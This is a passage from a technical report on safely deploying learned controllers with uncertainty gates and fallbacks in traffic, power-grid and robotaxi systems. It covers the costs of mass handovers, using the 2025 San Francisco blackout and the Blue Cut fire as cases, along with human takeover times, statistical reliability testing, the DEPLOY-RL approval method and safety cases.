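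Alternating the two algorithms by day would separate the effect of the learned policy from the effects of the rest of the project, because the ramps, pull-offs and lane-control signs would be the same under both. The software can already run the two side by side, so switching between them would be simple. The same design could compare the learned policy with and without an uncertainty gate.

A reduction in crashes is harder to detect than a reduction in energy use because crashes are much rarer than energy readings. A cooling plant gives a new measurement every five minutes, while this stretch of highway has about 1.4 recorded crashes a day. If the learned policy reduced crashes by 10% compared with the rule-based algorithm, a trial with an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level would need about three years of data from each, or six years in total. Missed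 warnings are frequent enough to compare within weeks, but a reduction in them can't be converted directly into a number of crashes prevented.

Drivers also remember how the signs behaved under the previous algorithm. Luo and colleagues could discard two hours of data after each change of controller and assume that the plant had settled. But commuters who learn on Monday that the signs often warn of queues that never appear may still ignore them on Tuesday, when the other algorithm is in control. Running each algorithm for longer, perhaps a month at a time, would reduce this effect but make the comparison more vulnerable to changes in season and traffic.

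## What handing over costs in operation

In simulation studies, usually only one vehicle, building or network at a time hands over to a fallback controller, which is always ready. In operation, many controllers may hand over in the same minute, the fallback may be a person who has not done the job for months, and somebody has to maintain a second system that rarely runs.

### Many handovers at once

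Suppose a city has 1,000 traffic signals, and each is under its fallback controller 1% of the time. If the gates act independently, about ten signals are in fallback at any moment, and the number exceeds 20 less than 0.2% of the time. If all the handovers come from citywide events such as snowstorms, the number is zero 99% of the time and 1,000 the rest. The handover rate is 1% in both cases, but a control room staffed to supervise 20 signals can cope only if the gates act independently.

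Gates on copies of the same policy will probably behave more like the second case, because identical networks give identical scores for the same observation. Zhang's grid gate handed control to its fallback optimiser in most of the episodes designed to be unusual, so a heatwave could switch many neighbouring grids with that design to their fallbacks on the same day.

Two incidents show what can happen when many devices respond to one disturbance. In one, driverless taxis waited for human confirmation, and in the other, solar inverters stopped at fixed electrical limits. Neither is a documented case of a gated reinforcement-learning policy.

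### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and wait for an answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in these requests created a backlog. The company had introduced the confirmation checks early in its deployment, when its fleet was smaller.

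Waymo (2026) later gave the California Public Utilities Commission a timeline. Some signals were out by noon, and for several hours the cars had no notable trouble with them. At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above usual and answers slowed. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars operated in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the commission's definition of needing outside help. In more than 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself, and staff retrieved the car manually in the rest. Waymo points out that the total also includes stops for other reasons, such as congestion and erratic drivers.

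Much of the burden fell on other people. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency wrote with the city's emergency services, lists 42 reported incidents with autonomous vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stalled Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another held up a public transport vehicle for 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent a total of two hours and 36 minutes on these calls, mostly on hold. Waymo said at a later city hearing that the surge in requests had also delayed answers on the hotline, according to a summary by SFCTA, the county transportation authority.

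Waymo's records and the city's differ in places. Waymo knew of two cases in which first responders had moved its cars, while the city found at least four involving autonomous vehicles. The city also warns that it did not design its records for this purpose, and that the cars' effects are hard to separate from those of the power cut.

Like an uncertainty gate, a request for confirmation passes a doubtful decision to a fallback. But Waymo did not attribute the requests to an ensemble or a reinforcement-learning policy in either of its accounts, so the incident is evidence about the capacity of a shared fallback, not about how well such a gate detects danger. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed and called the incident an "operational management failure".

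A shared fallback can quickly become overloaded. In a hypothetical fleet of 800 cars, each car normally requests help once every two hours, and five workers share the requests, taking 30 seconds to answer each one. The workers are busy two thirds of the time, and a car waits about six seconds on average. During a blackout, each car needs an answer after every 15 minutes of driving. Five workers can give at most 600 answers an hour, so each car receives one about every 80 minutes and stands still for 65 of them. The company would need at least 27 workers to keep up with this eightfold rise in the need for help.

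### The Blue Cut fire

The second incident involved no human fallback. On 16 August 2016, the Blue Cut fire in southern California reached a corridor of high-voltage power lines and caused 15 faults on them that day. NERC, which sets and enforces reliability standards for the North American grid, describes the consequences in its *1,200 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2017). At 11:45 a.m., protective equipment cleared one of the faults in about 0.04 seconds, but the grid lost 1,178 megawatts of solar power because inverters at the solar plants stopped supplying power in response to the fault. The fault itself had not disconnected any of the plants.

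About 700 megawatts of the loss came from a false frequency reading. The fault briefly distorted the voltage, and many inverters calculated a frequency of 57 hertz or less from the distorted signal. Their settings made them trip at that level within 10 milliseconds and stay off for at least five minutes. The grid's true frequency never fell below 59.867 hertz. Another 450 megawatts or so came from inverters that paused because the voltage was too low, and these took about two minutes to return to their previous output.

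The plants varied. NERC's *Inverter-Based Resource Disturbance Analysis* (2018) lists 26 solar developments and ten inverter manufacturers. But many manufacturers had misread the same reliability standard as requiring inverters to trip instantly at 57 hertz. Like the students in Knight and Leveson's experiment, they had worked separately and shared a misunderstanding. Gated controllers from different suppliers might therefore still hand over together if all the suppliers follow the same guidance on thresholds.

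The inverters used fixed limits on frequency and voltage, with no learned policy or estimate of uncertainty. They are relevant to gates because disconnecting was cautious for each inverter's own equipment but harmful when many did it together. Grid operators keep enough generation in reserve to replace their largest single expected loss, and losing many small plants at once can take away more than that reserve can replace. The utility and the grid operator found that solar plants had disconnected in this way eleven times between August 2016 and May 2017.

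### How long a person needs

Many systems hand control to a person instead of a conventional controller. Most measurements of how long this takes come from cars that drive themselves until they reach a limit and then ask the driver to take over. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on such cars. It defines takeover time as the interval between the request and the driver's first deliberate steering or braking, so it excludes the time the driver then needs to bring the car fully under control.

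The table combines figures from their review with figures from two other sources. *Analysing the effect of gender on the human–machine interaction*, a driving study from 2022, recorded the slowest, fastest and average takeover times. *Improving dependability in robotized bolting operations* (2025) measured how long an operator needed to take remote control of an industrial robot after its bolt driver failed.

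| Setting | Time to take over (seconds) | Average (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 520 cases in published driving studies | 0.69 to 19.79 (study averages) | 2.72 |
| 1,143 cases from four vehicle manufacturers | 0.83 to 3.10 (manufacturer averages) | 1.14 |
| Driving study, 2022 | 1.10 to 16.30 (individual takeovers) | 3.98 |
| Bolting robot, 20 trials | 3 to 10 (individual trials) | not reported |

The slow takeovers matter more than the average. At 25 metres per second, a car travels 68 metres in 2.72 seconds and about 408 metres in 16.3 seconds. Takeovers tend to be slower in heavy traffic. In an experiment by Körber and colleagues, cited by Liang and colleagues, young drivers with nothing else to do took over in 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic. Manufacturers report a lower average, so simulator results may not carry over to real cars, but the people in manufacturers'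 tests may have been unusually attentive.

A gate with a human fallback therefore has to trigger several seconds before the danger arrives. In road tests of two vehicles, *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* found that the request came only about half a second before the car left its lane. A lower threshold would give people more time but also cause more false alarms. Liang and colleagues found that earlier warnings improve takeovers only up to a point, because drivers may take a very early request for a false alarm and ignore it. They propose that the car predict how long the driver will need and add a margin, but say this needs further investigation.

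Operators of power networks and traffic centres usually have more time than drivers, but they have more to understand before they can act. An operator can also miss something, as happened once in the bolting trials. The operators completed 19 of the 20 tasks, but in the other, the robot collided with itself and the operator did not notice.

### Attention and practice

Researchers disagree about how far automation weakens people's response to its failures. The "lumberjack effect", named after the saying that taller trees fall harder, is the prediction that more automation improves performance and reduces workload when everything works, but worsens performance when the automation fails. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend this claim in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* with an analysis of 18 studies. In these studies, people who had relied on more automation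 were less aware of what the system was doing and handled failures less well. Few of the studies tested professional operators in realistic settings.

The main contrary evidence comes from Jamieson and Skraaning's *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019), in which expert operators carried out procedures in a full simulator of a nuclear plant with different amounts of automated help. They concluded that their results did not support the lumberjack effect.

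Wickens and colleagues reply that the experiment tested something else, because the automated assistant kept working when a valve in the plant failed and could still help the operators deal with it. They add that eight crews per condition may have been too few to detect a difference, and that the operators' own ratings fit the predicted effect. Either way, the experiment does not show how well operators respond when an uncertainty gate hands over control, because the policy then stops helping. Wickens and colleagues accept that the question remains open for complex workplaces.

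Loss of practice is easier to predict than loss of attention. Suppose five operators share control of a power network in three shifts a day, so each works about 219 shifts a year. If a policy takes over and the gate returns control to them on 2% of days, each operator runs the network for only four or five shifts a year. The gate selects unusual days, so these shifts fall in heatwaves, storms and equipment failures, and the operators no longer practise on ordinary days. A better policy makes this problem worse, because halving the number of handovers also halves the practice, and the remaining days are probably the hardest.

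Medical studies give some idea of how fast a rarely used skill fades, though medical procedures differ greatly from control-room work. *Low Frequency, High Complexity* found that emergency doctors' proficiency in a type of heart ultrasound fell by more than 30% after six months without practice or retraining. In *Microsurgical skill decay in novices one year after training*, beginners after a year kept about 76% of their gain in speed and 68% of their reduction in errors. Experienced operators may retain more than these trainees did, but they would also have to deal with a network that had changed since their last shift.

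Testing a gate with operators who ran the network by hand the week before would make the fallback look too reliable, and so overstate what the gate achieves.

### Computing and maintenance

An ensemble usually adds little computation to each decision. A network with 50 inputs, two layers of 256 units and 12 outputs has about 81,000 weights, so ten such networks need about 810,000 multiplications per decision. A processor core that performs a billion multiplications a second finishes these in less than a millisecond, a negligible delay for a traffic signal that decides every five seconds. Searching over many actions takes more computation. BCOOLER considers up to 100,000 actions with ten networks, or up to a million evaluations per decision. With networks of the size above, the same core would need about 80 seconds for a million evaluations, which is acceptable for a cooling plant that decides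 every five minutes but not for an inverter that must respond in milliseconds.

Waiting can cause more delay than computing. The seven-step delay of Li's smoothing method would be 35 seconds at the traffic signal.

Training an ensemble also takes more computation than training a single model, and an operator has to repeat it at each retraining. BCOOLER retrained every day. A training run that took 72 hours, as Hoel and colleagues' did, could keep to that schedule only if the ensemble members trained in parallel on several machines.

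The fallback controller needs maintenance even if it rarely acts. Engineers have to update an optimiser's network model after each new line or substation, and revise a signal plan as traffic changes. Neglect can go unnoticed because faults in a standby system appear only when somebody uses it. If a fallback develops a disabling fault once every two years on average and is used only every six months, it is out of order about 12% of the time. A monthly test would reduce this to about 2%. Running the fallback for one ordinary day a month would both test it and give operators practice, but would forgo about 3% of the policy's benefit.

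Retraining can also make a threshold obsolete. Suppose a developer sets it at 0.15, the 99th percentile of scores in familiar traffic. After retraining on another month of data, the ensemble members agree more closely, and the 99th percentile falls to 0.10. Traffic that scores 0.13 is now above the 99th percentile, but it doesn't cause a handover because the threshold is still 0.15. Recalculating the percentile is easy and restores the original false-alarm rate. The developer must also check again for missed hazards, because the retrained policy may fail in different situations from the old one.

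### The price of a needless handover

The performance lost to false alarms depends mainly on how well the fallback controller does the same job. At one site, BCOOLER used about 9% less energy than the ordinary controller. If a gate needlessly returned control to the ordinary controller a tenth of the time, the saving would fall to about 8%, but the building would stay cool. In Hoel and colleagues' study, where the fallback action was to stop, the full gate made the average crossing about 17 seconds longer.

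These averages apply only if handovers are spread out over time. In San Francisco, a dark traffic signal by itself was a minor problem for Waymo's cars, and on an ordinary day a short wait for confirmation would have caused little disruption. The same wait became a serious problem when hundreds of cars needed an answer in the same hour and blocked the roads around them. According to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some robotaxis blocked others. Operators may then need to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the remote-assistance system treats every vehicle as independent.

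### Staggered thresholds and delays

Designers could give each gate a slightly different threshold, so that a slowly growing disturbance would trigger only a few handovers at a time. Staff could treat the first ones as a warning and prepare for more. This would not help against a sudden change. If thresholds range from 0.10 to 0.20 and the score jumps from 0.05 to 0.50 between two decisions, every gate hands over at once. At Blue Cut, the false frequency reading appeared within a fraction of a second, so slightly different frequency limits would probably have helped little. Staggering the thresholds also leaves some places with looser gates than others, and looser gates miss more hazards.

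NERC recommended a short delay instead, so that inverters would ignore a distorted signal that lasts only an instant. It also recommended that inverters pausing for abnormal voltage begin to restore their output within five seconds. The delay works for the same reason as the smoothing in Li's controller, and it has the same drawback when the danger is real. These changes address the causes investigators found but did not end the wider problem. NERC's *2023 Southwest UT Disturbance Report* describes another widespread loss of solar power, in Utah in April 2023, and mentions many other events in which several plants stopped unexpectedly after ordinary grid faults.

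### Local fallbacks

A controller with its own fallback does not have to wait in a queue. A traffic signal can switch to actuated control in its own cabinet, and a car can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. Waymo chose this remedy and said in its filing that it can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests. A Waymo manager said at the city hearing that cars would not need to contact remote assistance at dark signals during a regionwide outage (ABC7 News, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, 2026).

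The 7,000 crossings are evidence that the cars can usually manage this. But the remedy removes a human check in the conditions that used to trigger it, so the cars could miss some hazards that would previously have led to a handover. Waymo has not published collision or error rates for crossings with and without confirmation, which would show how much protection the check provided. The regional setting also depends on somebody recognising the outage, and it would not cover an unfamiliar kind of event, such as an earthquake that damages roads as well as signals.

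Blue Cut shows that a local fallback can cause a shared problem. Each inverter acted by itself, without a queue, and the grid lost their combined output. A safe local mode has to keep providing some of the service, or at least do no harm when every controller uses it at once. Actuated control at each intersection probably meets that test in light traffic. On a busy main road, the signals would lose the coordination that lets vehicles pass several of them on green, and queues might spread from one junction to the next.

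### Limits on requests

Operators could also limit handovers to the number the fallback can support. In the hypothetical fleet, a system could count the cars waiting for an answer and, once the queue reached ten, switch any further car to a local mode or park it. The limit works only with such a local fallback, because leaving those cars under a policy flagged as unreliable would shorten the queue but lead to more missed hazards.

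Waymo has added an alert for sudden rises in requests about failed signals, so that staff can act sooner. On the day of the power cut, about 55 minutes passed between the surge in requests and the decision to suspend the service. The city received the most incident reports between 6 and 8 p.m., after the suspension, because cars already on the road still had to get off it. An earlier alert would leave more time to clear them from the road, but since the change, neither Waymo nor the city has reported a comparable outage that would test this.

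The remaining option is to provide more capacity. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, told Reuters that the government should require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures (Cyprus Mail, *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises*, 2026). Grid operators keep a similar reserve for the loss of their largest generator. A remote backup is expensive because most of the staff would be idle on ordinary days. The hypothetical fleet would need 22 extra workers available for a blackout that might come once in several years, and they would have had little practice at handling one.

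## Testing a policy before release

The decision to release a policy usually rests on a test in which the controller rarely or never fails. Such a test supports only a modest claim about safety unless it is very long.

### How long a clean test must be

Suppose that a controller fails in each trial with probability p, and that the trials are independent. The probability of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which a clean test would have only a 5% chance:

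(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

A test of 3,000 trials without a failure supports a claim, with 95% confidence, that the policy fails no more than once in 1,000 trials. The test needs about 3 times 1,000 trials because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If one failure occurs during the test, the same claim requires about 4,740 trials.

The rule also works for hours of operation. Supporting a claim of no more than one failure in ten million hours takes about 30 million hours without a failure. That is about 3,400 years for one controller, or 3.4 years for 1,000 identical controllers. Butler and Finelli's 1993 paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considered a stricter requirement, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. If 10,000 copies of a system with that failure rate ran at once, the first failure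 would occur after 114 years on average.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion using a Bayesian argument. If an assessor starts with no knowledge of the failure rate and then sees t₀ hours without a failure, the probability of another t hours without one is t₀ / (t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours without a failure, the system has a 99% chance of running for another ten hours without failing, but only a 50% chance of running for another 1,000.

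Simulation can make long tests practical. If 100 computers each simulate traffic 100 times faster than real time, they complete 30 million hours in about four months. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accepted that cheap computing had made long tests easier to run. They argued that other doubts then matter more, such as whether the software that runs the tests and judges the results is correct. For a traffic policy, that software includes the simulator, and even 30 million hours of testing inside it will not reveal the simulator's errors.

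### Decisions that are not independent

Successive control decisions are not independent trials. A traffic signal makes thousands of decisions a day, but consecutive ones involve almost the same queues, weather and detector readings. Successes and failures therefore tend to come in runs, and a second success in a row adds little evidence.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, describe such tests with two unknown quantities: the probability x that an execution of the software fails, and the probability λ that the next one fails if the last one did. If both stay constant and each result depends only on the one before, the probability that a failure follows a success is

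x(1 − λ) / (1 − x)

If x is one in 1,000 and λ is 0.9, a run of failures begins after about one success in 10,000. A test with no failures must then include about 30,000 executions to support the same claim, instead of the 3,000 needed if failures were independent. In Ding and colleagues' building model, 68% to 89% of large prediction errors immediately followed another. If control failures clustered as strongly, a test with no failures would have to be three to nine times as long as if they were independent.

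Counting whole days is more cautious than counting decisions. The Nashville speed-limit policy made 35 million decisions in its first six months, but over only about 180 days of traffic. Even if all 180 had been free of failures, they would support an upper limit of only about one bad day in 60. Days are not fully independent either, because a faulty detector or a heatwave can affect a whole week.

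The test conditions must also resemble those in operation. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out in 1993 that a program's reliability depends on its environment, and that nobody could use tests in one environment to predict reliability in another. A summer of testing without failures therefore puts no bound on how often a controller will fail in snow.

### Fixes and retraining

A failure during testing usually leads to a fix, after which the earlier clean trials may no longer count. Littlewood and Strigini argued that a bad fix can make a program worse by any amount, so only a long clean run after the fix can restore confidence. Repeated fixing also brings diminishing returns, because the most frequent faults show up first and the remaining ones take longer to find and contribute less to the failure rate. In their data from a command and control system, the estimated mean time to the next failure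 rose from 289 units after 40 failures to 1,054 after 130. This 3.6-fold improvement took nearly 12 times as much total test time.

Retraining is a more drastic change than an ordinary fix because it can alter every weight in the network. A policy retrained to handle football traffic better may also behave differently on a quiet morning. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) requires all the testing behind a reliability claim to use the same version of the software. The cooling controller BCOOLER made a decision every five minutes and was retrained every day, so each version made at most 288 decisions. Even if those decisions were independent and none failed, they could not support a claim that the failure rate was below about 1%.

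### Using earlier knowledge

A Bayesian assessor can shorten the test by starting with some confidence in the controller. But when a test produces few or no failures, the result depends heavily on that initial belief. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) therefore uses conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only a limited belief, such as 90% confidence that the failure rate meets a design goal. The method then uses the least favourable probability distribution that fits this belief.

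Let θ be the assessor's initial confidence that the failure rate is no higher than a goal ε. After n clean, independent trials, the confidence that the rate is no higher than a less strict limit p is at least

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

With a goal of one failure in 10,000 and a limit of one in 1,000, the formula gives these test lengths:

| Initial confidence that the goal is met | Clean trials for 95% confidence in the limit |
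|---|---|
| 90% | 830 |
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 10% | 5,710 |

Strong initial confidence shortens the test from the simple rule's 3,000 trials to well under 1,000, while weak confidence lengthens it. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) extends the method to tests with occasional failures, which are hard to avoid in road testing.

The initial confidence needs its own evidence. Littlewood and Strigini considered a development method that had succeeded in all n of its previous projects. An assessor with no other information should expect the next project to succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2), so 90% confidence requires eight successes in eight projects. Few learned controllers have run on public infrastructure, and their operators would need long records to show that each had met a goal as strict as one failure in 10,000.

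*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes existing methods for counting operation before a software change as evidence about the new version, for example by assuming that the change was an improvement. For a retrained policy, that assumption needs testing. The paper also describes staged deployment, in which operators limit exposure at first and expand it as the system accumulates operation without failures.

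### Testing the gate as well

Adding a gate does not by itself shorten the test. Suppose a policy fails in one episode in 1,000, the gate catches 90% of these failures, and the fallback controller never fails. The combined system then fails in one episode in 10,000, and showing this directly takes about 30,000 episodes without a failure.

Testing the gate separately takes almost as long. If the gate catches all 29 failures in a test, a developer can claim with 95% confidence that it misses at most 10% of failures. But a policy that fails once in 1,000 episodes takes about 29,000 episodes to fail 29 times. A developer can save time by searching for conditions that make the policy fail, although those failures may be easier or harder for the gate to detect than the ones that occur in operation.

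### DEPLOY-RL, step by step

Jang, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *DEPLOY-RL*, combine such a search with a statistical rule for approving policies. The developer first writes a "contract" that specifies the mix of operating conditions, the highest acceptable failure rate and the fallback controller. In their tests, 70% of the conditions were normal and 30% were stressful, with disturbances such as sensor noise, delays and drift. They scored each simulated run on broken limits, the severity of the worst outcomes and the time to recover. A score below 0.8 counted as a failure, and a policy was unsafe if it failed in more than 5% of runs under the contract.

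The method has four steps:

1. **Search for the failure boundary.** A Gaussian process predicts the policy's score in untested conditions. The program chooses the next condition to simulate by favouring predictions close to 0.8, high uncertainty and conditions that are common under the contract. It does not spend many runs on conditions where the policy clearly succeeds or fails.
2. **Predict the risk.** A neural network receives a summary of the search and outputs a risk p̂ between 0 and 1. Jang and colleagues trained it on 200 policies.
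3. **Calibrate.** They compare the predicted risk with the true label, safe or unsafe, for 500 other policies, and use the errors to set a safety margin q.
4. **Decide.** The policy is approved if p̂ + q is at most 0.05 and rejected if p̂ alone is above 0.05. Otherwise the method abstains and the fallback controller runs the plant.

The third step uses conformal calibration, which sets a margin from past errors. Suppose a forecaster has made 99 errors of different sizes, and the margin equals the 90th smallest. If the next error comes from the same process, it is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 errors, so it has a 10% chance of exceeding the margin. This chance is the same for a poor forecaster, but the margin will be wide.

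In DEPLOY-RL, an error counts only if the network underestimates the risk of an unsafe policy. With 500 calibration policies and a permitted error rate of 10%, the margin is the 451st smallest error. If the margin is 0.02, DEPLOY-RL approves a policy with a predicted risk of 0.01, abstains on one with 0.04, and rejects one with 0.08.

### The results in simulation

Jang and colleagues tested the method on a private simulator of a papermaking plant and on the Tennessee Eastman process, a public benchmark that simulates a chemical plant. They defined the false-approval rate as the share of approved policies that were unsafe. Coverage is the share of policies that received a definite answer, whether approval or rejection. The figures average the two plants:

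| Method | False approvals | Coverage | False approvals at 85% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble-based approval | 8.6% | 79.8% | 8.2% |
| Boundary search without contract weighting | not reported | not reported | 7.2% |
| DEPLOY-RL | 4.4% | 88.6% | 4.8% |

In the main comparison, DEPLOY-RL had half the false-approval rate of the best baseline, which used an ensemble. Its advantage was smaller at equal coverage, where another boundary-search method had a false-approval rate of 7.2%. Without abstention, DEPLOY-RL's rate rose to 16.4%.

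The results depend on how well the contract matches reality. False approvals rose to 7.2% when 10% of the conditions differed from the contract, and to 19.4% when 30% did. Regular recalibration reduced the 19.4% rate to 9.2%. When the method was developed on one plant and used on the other, the false-approval rate was 12% to 15%. Approval before release is therefore vulnerable to the same distribution shifts as the policy.

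The standard for a safe policy was also lenient. A policy could fail in one of every 20 runs, each representing eight hours of papermaking, and still count as safe. That failure rate may be tolerable when failure means slightly too damp paper, but not when a controller could black out a district.

### What the guarantee covers

DEPLOY-RL comes with a mathematical guarantee:

P(policy is approved and unsafe) ≤ 0.10

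This limits the probability that a policy is both approved and unsafe, not the probability that an approved policy is unsafe. If a company submits 1,000 policies, the guarantee allows an average of up to 100 that are both approved and unsafe. That could be up to one in eight approved policies if the method approves 800, or up to half if it approves only 200. The measured 4.4% is a share of approved policies, so it is better than the guarantee requires, but it comes from two simulators, and the theorem does not guarantee the same rate elsewhere.

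The guarantee also assumes that the new policy and the calibration policies are exchangeable, meaning roughly that they come from the same process and could be swapped without changing the statistics. Jang and colleagues produced their calibration policies from 18 combinations of training settings and 28 random seeds, which they call a practical approximation. A developer who trains 20 policies and submits the one with the lowest predicted risk breaks this assumption, because that choice favours policies whose risk the network has underestimated. To restore the guarantee, each calibration policy would also have to be the one with the lowest predicted risk in its own group of 20, so 500 calibration cases would require training 10,000 policies.

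The method's equations also imply that approval is possible only if about nine in ten calibration policies are either safe or have a predicted risk of at least 0.95. Approval requires p̂ + q ≤ 0.05, and the predicted risk p̂ cannot be negative, so the margin q must be at most 0.05. Since q is the 451st smallest of 500 calibration errors, at least 451 of them must be at most 0.05. A safe policy always has an error of zero, while an unsafe policy has an error of 1 − p̂, which is at most 0.05 only if p̂ is at least 0.95.

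This condition can be severe. If 450 calibration policies are safe with a predicted risk of 0 and 50 are unsafe with a predicted risk of 0.90, the network separates them perfectly, but the 451st smallest error is 0.10, so the method cannot approve any policy. With one fewer unsafe policy, the margin drops to zero and the method never abstains.

The guarantee is also weakest when few policies are unsafe. If fewer than 10% of all policies are unsafe, approving every policy would satisfy it. If more are unsafe, the network must already rate most of the excess as almost certainly unsafe. In the tests, 29.4% of policies trained with PPO, a standard method, were false approvals without a gate. If the same share of the calibration policies were unsafe, that would be 147 policies, and the network would have to give at least 98 of them a risk of 0.95 or more. Most of the protection therefore has to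 come from the network's accuracy, with calibration as a check on it.

### A simpler test of the same policy

A developer could instead run the candidate policy in conditions drawn at random from the contract. If 59 runs produce no failures, the developer can claim with 95% confidence that the policy fails in less than 5% of those conditions. A test of 153 runs supports the same claim with up to three failures, and a policy with a true failure rate of 1% would pass it 93% of the time. DEPLOY-RL's search used an average of 152 runs per policy, in addition to the simulations for training and calibration.

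The direct test does not require other policies or exchangeability between them, although testing many candidates and picking a winner would still cause problems. Jang and colleagues do not list the direct test among their baselines. A boundary search shows the developer which conditions cause failures. Running both would give the developer a failure rate and a list of weaknesses to correct.

Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Bayesian Deployment Approval for Learned Landing Controllers under Finite Rollout Validation*, tested policies in this way. Their controllers landed a vehicle in a simplified two-dimensional simulation with random starting conditions and disturbances. A landing was safe only if the position, speed, angle and leg contact at touchdown were all within limits. Controllers needed a true success rate of at least 95%, and after each landing Jiang and Yang updated the probability that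 the controller met this requirement. They approved the controller if the probability reached 95%, rejected it if the probability fell to 5%, and otherwise continued testing. Each test used at least 30 landings and at most 100.

Testing covered 12 versions of controllers, saved at different stages of training. One passed, nine failed and two remained undecided after 100 landings. One of the undecided controllers had a reported success rate of 95.7%, but the probability that its true rate met the 95% requirement was only 57%. The controller that passed succeeded in 99% of landings, and the probability that it met the requirement was 96.5%.

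These results agree with the 3/n rule. Jiang and Yang first assumed that every success rate was equally likely, which has the same effect as adding one clean trial. A controller can therefore pass after 58 clean landings, or after 92 landings with one failure, but cannot pass within 100 if it fails twice. The reported approval after 74 landings does not fit these thresholds, so the paper may contain an error or leave out a difference in the procedure.

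A 95% success rate would be far too low for real aircraft, and Jiang and Yang present their settings as an illustration. Raising the requirement to 99.9% would increase the minimum test from 58 clean landings to 2,994. Repeated attempts weaken the test. A controller with a true success rate just below 95% would pass about 8% of the time, but if 12 such controllers took the test, at least one would pass about 62% of the time.

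### An examination for air-traffic agents

A count of failures does not show how a controller avoided them, but human examiners can also judge its method. In *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) adapted an examination for trainee air traffic controllers to computer programs. The examination comes from the basic course at NATS, a British air-traffic service, and follows the national regulator's training requirements.

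The examination covered Hawk, a program that follows rules based on interviews with experts, and Falcon, a program that searches for efficient flight paths. Neither uses reinforcement learning, but a learned policy could be given the same examination. Each program controlled simulated traffic in three 30-minute exercises that the developers had not seen. Instructors watched and graded safety, controlling, planning and coordination with neighbouring sectors. A certified assessor then reviewed their reports and decided whether each skill was satisfactory. To pass, a program had to be satisfactory in all four skills.

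| Program and date | Skills judged satisfactory | Skills judged unsatisfactory |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Coordination | Safety, controlling and planning |
| Hawk, January 2025 | None | All four |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Controlling, planning and coordination | Safety |

Hawk improved after its developers used the examiners' comments to revise it, for example by making it detect conflicts earlier. If the second round used the same exercises, some of the improvement may not carry over to new traffic.

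Both programs failed on safety even though the assessor found that they had kept aircraft the required distance apart. The course also requires controllers to give instructions that would keep aircraft separated even if no further instructions followed, and despite changes in the wind or slow responses from pilots. The comments on Hawk listed six failures to ensure separation and one unsafe instruction. A test that counted only losses of separation would have recorded no failures, but three exercises last only 90 minutes in total. By the 3/n rule, 90 minutes without a loss are compatible with a rate as high as two per hour.

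The examiners' judgements were fairly consistent. In a separate check, at least seven instructors graded each of 19 exercises, some controlled by trainees and some by programs. Their agreement was 0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and was about the same for programs as for people. The examination left out radio communication and human factors, and the basic course is only the start of a controller's training. A program could also pass three exercises and still fail on a kind of traffic that none of them included. Humans who pass have also shown in classes and written tests that they understand the work.

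The course's definition of safety would be useful for a system with an uncertainty gate. If the policy always leaves aircraft on paths that stay separated without further instructions, a human who takes over has time to understand the traffic before acting.

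## Standards, law and the safety case

Before putting a gated controller into service, an operator needs a clean test result and reasons to believe that the test conditions match real operating conditions, that the fallback controller can cope, and that the next retraining will not invalidate the test result. A *safety case* brings these together in a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Engineers often draw it in Goal Structuring Notation, a diagram that splits a broad claim into narrower ones until each rests on a test result, an analysis or a stated assumption.

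For a gated signal controller, the broad claim might be that queues will not back up onto a motorway more often than an agreed rate. It depends on five narrower claims:

- The operator has defined the operating conditions.
- The gate detects departures from them in time.
- The fallback controller is safe from the state it inherits.
- The transfer itself is safe.
- The operator controls changes after release.

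Strong evidence for four of these does not make up for a gap in the fifth.

### Defining the operating conditions

The operator has to write down the conditions the policy is meant for, such as the range of demand, the weather, the road layout and the state of the detectors. Each limit has to be measurable, so "no heavy rain" is of little use at a junction without a rain sensor. The evidence is training and test records that cover the conditions inside the limits, including unusual combinations.

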